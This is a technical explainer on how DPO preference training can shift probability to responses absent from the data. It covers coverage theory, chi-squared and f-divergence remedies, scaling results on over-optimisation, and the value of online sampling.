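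Discarding similar pairs may throw away useful information. The method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* keeps pairs whose two responses are almost equally likely under the reference model. For those pairs, it tries small random changes to the model and favours those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of following the gradient of a loss. The paper's tests include the more recent Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, and it reports better win rates after adjusting for length. These tests evaluate a remedy, and the paper relies on Razin and colleagues' results with Gemma-2B-IT for evidence of the refusal failure itself.

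The number of good answers also matters, because a request for advice has many that could gain probability, while a question about a date has only one, however the model phrases it. Shi and colleagues' results show this within a single set of models. On open-ended prompts, quality peaked at a moderate likelihood for the chosen responses. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy was higher in models that kept that likelihood higher. The researchers first scored these answers by their overlap with reference answers. They then had GPT-4o judge them, in case differences in style had affected the scores, and found a similar trend.

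The starting model matters most when good answers are rare. Suppose DPO removes a wrong answer with probability 0.30, and the freed probability spreads over the remaining answers in proportion to their current probabilities. The table compares a problem the model usually gets right with one it usually gets wrong.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Share of freed probability that goes to the correct answer |
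|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.50 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Harder problem | 0.10 | 0.14 | 14% |

On the harder problem, 86% of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. If it concentrated on the most likely remaining answer instead, the correct answer would gain all of it on the easier problem and could lose probability on the harder one. This would help explain why the model in Pang and colleagues' experiment improved with plain DPO on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, where its initial accuracy was 55.6% and 77.8%, but not on MATH, where it was 12.5%.

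## What does the redistribution do to the guarantees of offline alignment?

DPO is an offline method. It learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs and takes no samples from the model during training. If the assumptions behind its derivation hold, the policy that minimises the DPO loss still maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. That policy's expected reward can't be lower than the reference model's, because the reference model has a KL penalty of zero.

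The promise depends on these assumptions:

- The raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one hidden reward behind them.
- The policy class (all the distributions the model can produce as its weights vary) includes the ideal policy.
- The pairs cover every possible response, so that fitting them determines each response's reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

Displacement most directly affects the last guarantee. When probability moves to unseen responses, the model's quality comes to depend on text that no rater has judged.

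### Equal loss, unequal reward

Policies A and B have the same DPO loss, but A can improve on the reference model while B does much worse. Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 1, the rejected one 0 and the unseen one −2. The reference model's expected reward is then 0.25. Policy A gives the unseen response a probability of 0.192 and has an expected reward of 0.42. Policy B gives it a probability of 0.9495 and has an expected reward of −1.85.

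Both policies also rank the pair correctly, so they have the same preference accuracy (the share of pairs where the chosen response has the higher implicit reward). Neither the loss nor the accuracy shows that one model improved and the other became much worse. For any policy that makes the chosen response 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the expected reward is about $0.99 - 2.99u$, where $u$ is the unseen response's probability. This reward drops below the reference model's once $u$ passes 25%.

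Training all the way to the minimum of the loss would not help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 1 and 0 imply that raters prefer the chosen response 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO matches that rate when the chosen response is about 22,000 times as likely as the rejected one. The unseen response can still have any probability, so the expected reward at the minimum can be anywhere from nearly 1 to nearly −2.

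### Global and single-policy coverage

Theorists describe how well the data cover a policy by comparing its probabilities with those of the distribution that produced the data. They usually assume that this was the reference model. Global coverage requires a bound on the ratio for every policy the model might learn:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

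Single-policy coverage requires a bound for only one policy, usually the best one. A common version averages the ratio over that policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The table gives this coefficient for the three-response example.

| Policy | Unseen share | Expected reward | KL (nats) | $C^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
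| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Policy A | 0.192 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.79 |
| Policy B | 0.9495 | −1.85 | 2.02 | 9.02 |
| Always the chosen response | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.22 |

Global coverage holds here with a constant of 10, since no policy can raise the unseen response's probability from 0.10 to more than 1. If the pairs came from the reference model, the chance that this response is missing from 20 pairs would be only 1.5%. But preference datasets often have just one pair per prompt, so they omit nearly every response the model could write to a given prompt, and the model has to generalise from other prompts.

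For whole responses, the global constant is enormous. If the reference model assigns a response a probability of $10^{-110}$ and the trained model could learn to produce it every time, the constant is at least $10^{110}$.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than reinforcement learning

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage, while RLHF with online sampling can work with less. Their assumptions favour DPO. They assume that true rewards are bounded and that the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's samples, whereas earlier counterexamples, such as Xu and colleagues', allow the implicit reward to be wrong by any amount.

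The counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are each too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so each of these two responses has $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times the probability it should have, and the rest goes to the third response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the total probability to the third response. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same error moves 63%.

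Because the reference model gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, and the KL penalty alone sends the objective to minus infinity. A softmax model never assigns exactly zero probability, so the damage would be smaller in practice. If the reference probability were one in a million and rewards ranged from −2 to 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to that response would lower the reward by at most 0.29 and add about 0.10 to the penalty (with $\beta$ at 0.1).

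In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee object that DPO might never produce the implicit reward in this counterexample. The objection is fair because Song and colleagues show only that a bad policy can fit the data well, not that training would find it.

They also prove that, with global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best possible objective is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, because moving from the reference model's samples to another policy's can magnify the reward error by at most a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}$. The bound applies to the reward lost, net of the KL penalty, but not to the probability of unseen responses. For language models it is too loose to be useful. In the one-in-a-million case, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is a million, so a reward error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$ gives a bound of order 10,000,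 while the actual shortfall was about 0.4.

For RLHF, they assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimised policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, and its average score can exceed the reference model's by at most $2R'$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Coverage then only has to hold for policies within that KL divergence of the reference model, and the bound on the shortfall uses the largest ratio among those policies instead of $C_{\text{glo}}$. The result limits both the reward lost and how far probability can move, but only loosely. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL divergence can reach 20 nats, and a response can become almost 500 million times as likely as before.

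Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Developers commonly prevent this by clipping or normalising the scores, but nothing in DPO's loss stops an unseen response's log-ratio from growing.

### When the unseen response is the best one

Song and colleagues also describe a case in which displacement is exactly what one would want. Three responses lie on a line, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The data contain only the first two responses. If the second is worth 4.5 more than the first, the third must be worth another 4.5, because it lies the same distance further along the line. A policy built on the same features can therefore learn from the first two responses that the third is best and move probability to it from both.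 (The weights printed in the paper, 10 and 1, would make the third response the worst, so the intended order must be 1 and 10.)

The test used 100 responses, each described by 16 features, with preference pairs drawn only from the first 50. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the chosen responses became less likely on average, while the best response became more likely even though it was not in any of the pairs. In this test, the chosen responses' loss of probability was part of a correct generalisation.

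In another test, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half even though it had no information about their quality. This is odd because, with one logit per response, a uniform starting point and plain gradient descent, the changes in the covered responses' logits sum to zero, so the unseen responses' total probability can only fall. Some detail of the set-up must explain the increase.

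Coverage therefore depends on both the responses in the data and how far the model can generalize from them. Nobody knows how to check this for a large language model, whose features are learned and change during training.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to protect against errors in the reward. Suppose a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on the reference model's samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on another policy's samples is at most

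$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right]\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $C^\pi$ therefore measures how much one can trust the reward after probability has moved. It equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and a huge $C^\pi$. Policy B has a divergence of about 2 nats and a coefficient of 9. Another policy could have the same divergence while putting 5% of its probability on a response to which the reference model gave less than $10^{-19}$. Its coefficient would be about $3\times10^{16}$, so the reward's accuracy on reference samples would be almost no evidence of its accuracy on that response.

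Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with another function of the probability ratio:

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range. Because of the extra $z$, the loss no longer depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the $\chi$PO loss is 0.425 for policy A and 0.485 for policy B, while the DPO loss is 0.489 for both. The loss on this pair still doesn't determine the unseen response's share, since policy B could match A's loss by lowering the rejected response's probability further.

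The main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. Let $J$ be the expected true reward without any penalty, $n$ the number of pairs and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. If $\beta$ suits $\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

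Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards. The theorem's bound on the lost reward depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$ and of no other policy. If $\pi^*$ is the reference model, whose coverage coefficient is 1, the bound implies that with enough data $\chi$PO can't do much worse than the model it started from.

Huang and colleagues' new penalty also limits how much probability any response can gain at the optimum. A response's probability can grow by a factor of at most $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, up to a constant, compared with $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under KL alone. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are 11 and about 22,000. The limit also applies to whole classes of responses, so if harmful answers made up 0.1% of the reference model's output, they could reach about 1.1%. If they made up 20%, the limit would exceed 100% and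 rule out nothing. The penalty therefore protects against responses that are rare under the reference model, which may not be the ones missing from the preference data.

### A bad response outside the data

Huang and colleagues compare the two penalties on a problem with four responses. Two are rare, and one of those is the best of the four while the other is worthless. The learner is told that one is good and one is bad, but not which. With ten pairs sampled from the reference model, about one dataset in eight contains neither rare response, so the data don't show which one is good and the learner may pick the wrong one.

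The table shows the optimal policies after a wrong guess, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | KL penalty (DPO) | $\chi$PO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fairly good | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Rare, best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| **Expected reward** | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

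DPO takes probability from both common responses, which are the only ones in the data, and gives nearly all of it to a bad response. With the new penalty, the bad response still gains probability, but so does the fairly good one, and the expected reward rises.

A larger $\beta$ would help DPO. Its expected reward peaks at about 0.335 when $\beta$ is near 0.55, not far below the other method's. But Huang and colleagues show that the gap between the two methods at their best settings matters more as the dataset grows, because DPO's error shrinks far more slowly.

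They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not give the same guarantee for general model classes, and that the combination fails on a problem of this kind. Razin and colleagues and Pang and colleagues saw improvements with such a term on particular datasets, which is compatible with the lack of a general guarantee.

### What the chi-squared penalty costs

The new penalty also holds back good responses. If the best answer is very rare under the reference model, as in Song and colleagues' example of useful extrapolation, $\chi$PO can raise its probability only by a limited factor. A smaller $\beta$ loosens this limit but gives less protection against mistakes.

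The best $\beta$ depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and developers don't know this coverage. They can still choose a $\beta$ that gives a guarantee relative to every policy, but the bound then grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$ rather than to its square root. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy and that implicit rewards are bounded.

The bound is also too large to be a useful numerical guarantee. If $\Pi$ includes every possible setting of an 8-billion-parameter model's 16-bit weights, then $\log|\Pi|\approx9\times10^{10}$. With 100,000 pairs, the bound would be thousands of times larger than the range of the reward. The theorem is better read as a result about how the error depends on coverage.

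The guarantee also requires preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can represent their choices. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which can include such cycles, no algorithm can have a guarantee based only on coverage of the best policy, however many pairs it receives.

The theorem applies only to the optimum, so it doesn't show that training will avoid displacement on the way there. In the $\chi$PO loss, the push on each response's log-probability is proportional to $1+z$. Both ratios $z$ start at 1, so the first step on a pair goes in the same direction as DPO's. If both responses then lose probability, the upward push on the chosen one is at most twice the downward push on the rejected one. Once both log-probabilities have fallen by several nats, the pushes are almost equal again.

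Huang and colleagues tested $\chi$PO on Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
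| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At each method's best setting, the difference between $\chi$PO and DPO is within the noise. $\chi$PO tolerates bad settings better, but the comparison somewhat overstates this advantage because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO than in DPO.

### Guarantees about probabilities alone

Some results concern only the probabilities of particular responses, not the reward. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state that if the data contain no examples of some high-reward response, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. This holds only for the direct effect of the loss, which has no term for such responses. Shared parameters and the rescaling of probabilities can still make them more or less likely, so displaced probability can still reach them. The theorem gives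 no limit on the reward lost or on the total probability of unseen responses.

Another of their theorems describes the policy that minimises the DPO loss without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

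With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 1,024. If neither distribution produces a response, the fraction is zero over zero and the response's weight is undefined.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* proposes a condition on the penalty. It replaces KL with an $f$-divergence, $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, for some function $f$. The paper proves that applying the penalty only to responses in the data would give the same DPO-style loss. If the reward model scores some unseen response at least as high as both responses in the pair, every optimal policy under this partial penalty lowers both to at most $c$ times their reference probabilities. Here $c$ is the point at which $f$ is lowest, and the result requires $c \le 1$. For KL,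 $f(t)=t\log t$, so $c=1/e$, or about 0.37.

The paper therefore calls a function displacement-resistant if it reaches its minimum at 1 or above. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. It removes one reason for the responses in the data to lose probability, but it sets no lower bound on the chosen response's probability and doesn't limit the reward lost or the unseen share.

The condition also depends on how one writes $f$. The function $t\log t-t+1$ gives the same KL divergence as $t\log t$, because the added terms cancel when summed over all responses. It also gives the same DPO loss, which depends only on differences in the slope of $f$. But its minimum is at 1, so by this criterion ordinary DPO would be displacement-resistant.

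SquaredPO, the paper's own method, must therefore resist displacement for some other reason, possibly because its loss flattens sooner. It uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which divides each log-ratio by the probability ratio. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a rejected response that has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability adds 0.46 to the reward margin in DPO and 46 in SquaredPO. At that point the SquaredPO loss is almost flat, so further training barely changes the probability of either response.

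### When the model cannot represent the reward

Full coverage isn't enough if the policy class is too limited. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO picks the reward function closest to the true one among those the model can express as log-ratios. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, so changing those frequencies can change the policy even with unlimited, correctly generated preferences.

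In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ therefore favours the response worth 2 over the one worth 3. If nearly all comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO fits them by setting $\theta$ to $1/\beta$.

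With $\beta=1$, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, the probability of the response worth 2 rises to 67%, and the expected reward drops from 2.00 to 1.85. The model could have produced the best response almost every time by lowering $\theta$ instead. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from the same data if each comparison appeared often enough, and reinforcement learning would then lower $\theta$.

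This result concerns lost reward and doesn't involve unseen responses. It is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on reference samples. It is unclear how much the result matters for large models, which are far more flexible than a one-parameter policy but still can't adjust every response independently. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the reward fit depends less on what the policy can express.

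### Over-optimisation in practice

In *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues looked for similar failures in practice by training Pythia models with seven values of $\beta$ for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased, and they followed the same pattern as the chosen responses became less likely. With weaker penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest models deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

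A curve that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also described these results:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the logarithm probably has no special significance.

In the study, neither the training loss nor preference accuracy predicted which models would have higher win rates. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. This is what one would expect if policies with similar losses can differ as much as A and B do, but the study did not measure how much probability had moved to unseen responses.

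### What sampling during training adds

Defenders of offline training can reply that online methods have the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning repeatedly uses the reward model to score new responses, many of which may be unlike its training data. The reward model can give poor responses high scores, and the KL penalty has not been enough to prevent this. Over-optimisation was a known problem in RLHF before DPO existed. In the three-response example, RLHF would also lead to policy B if the reward model overrated the unseen response by enough.

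Sampling from the model during training applies the KL penalty to the responses that have gained probability. Song and colleagues isolated this effect with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own unlabelled samples, without a reward model or new preferences. Compared with DPO on Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO, so the KL penalty probably explains only part of the advantage of online training.

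In the three-response example, this penalty would favour policy A over policy B, because B is much further from the reference model. But the penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the unseen response. Among all policies that make the chosen response 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the KL divergence is lowest when the unseen response has a probability of 17%, up from 10% in the reference model.

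Only new judgements can correct that. Ten samples from policy B would almost all be the unseen response, and under the Bradley–Terry model a rater would prefer the chosen response to it 95% of the time. With those comparisons added to the data, lowering the unseen response's probability would directly reduce the loss. Other unseen responses could then gain probability, so developers would have to sample and label again as the model changed.
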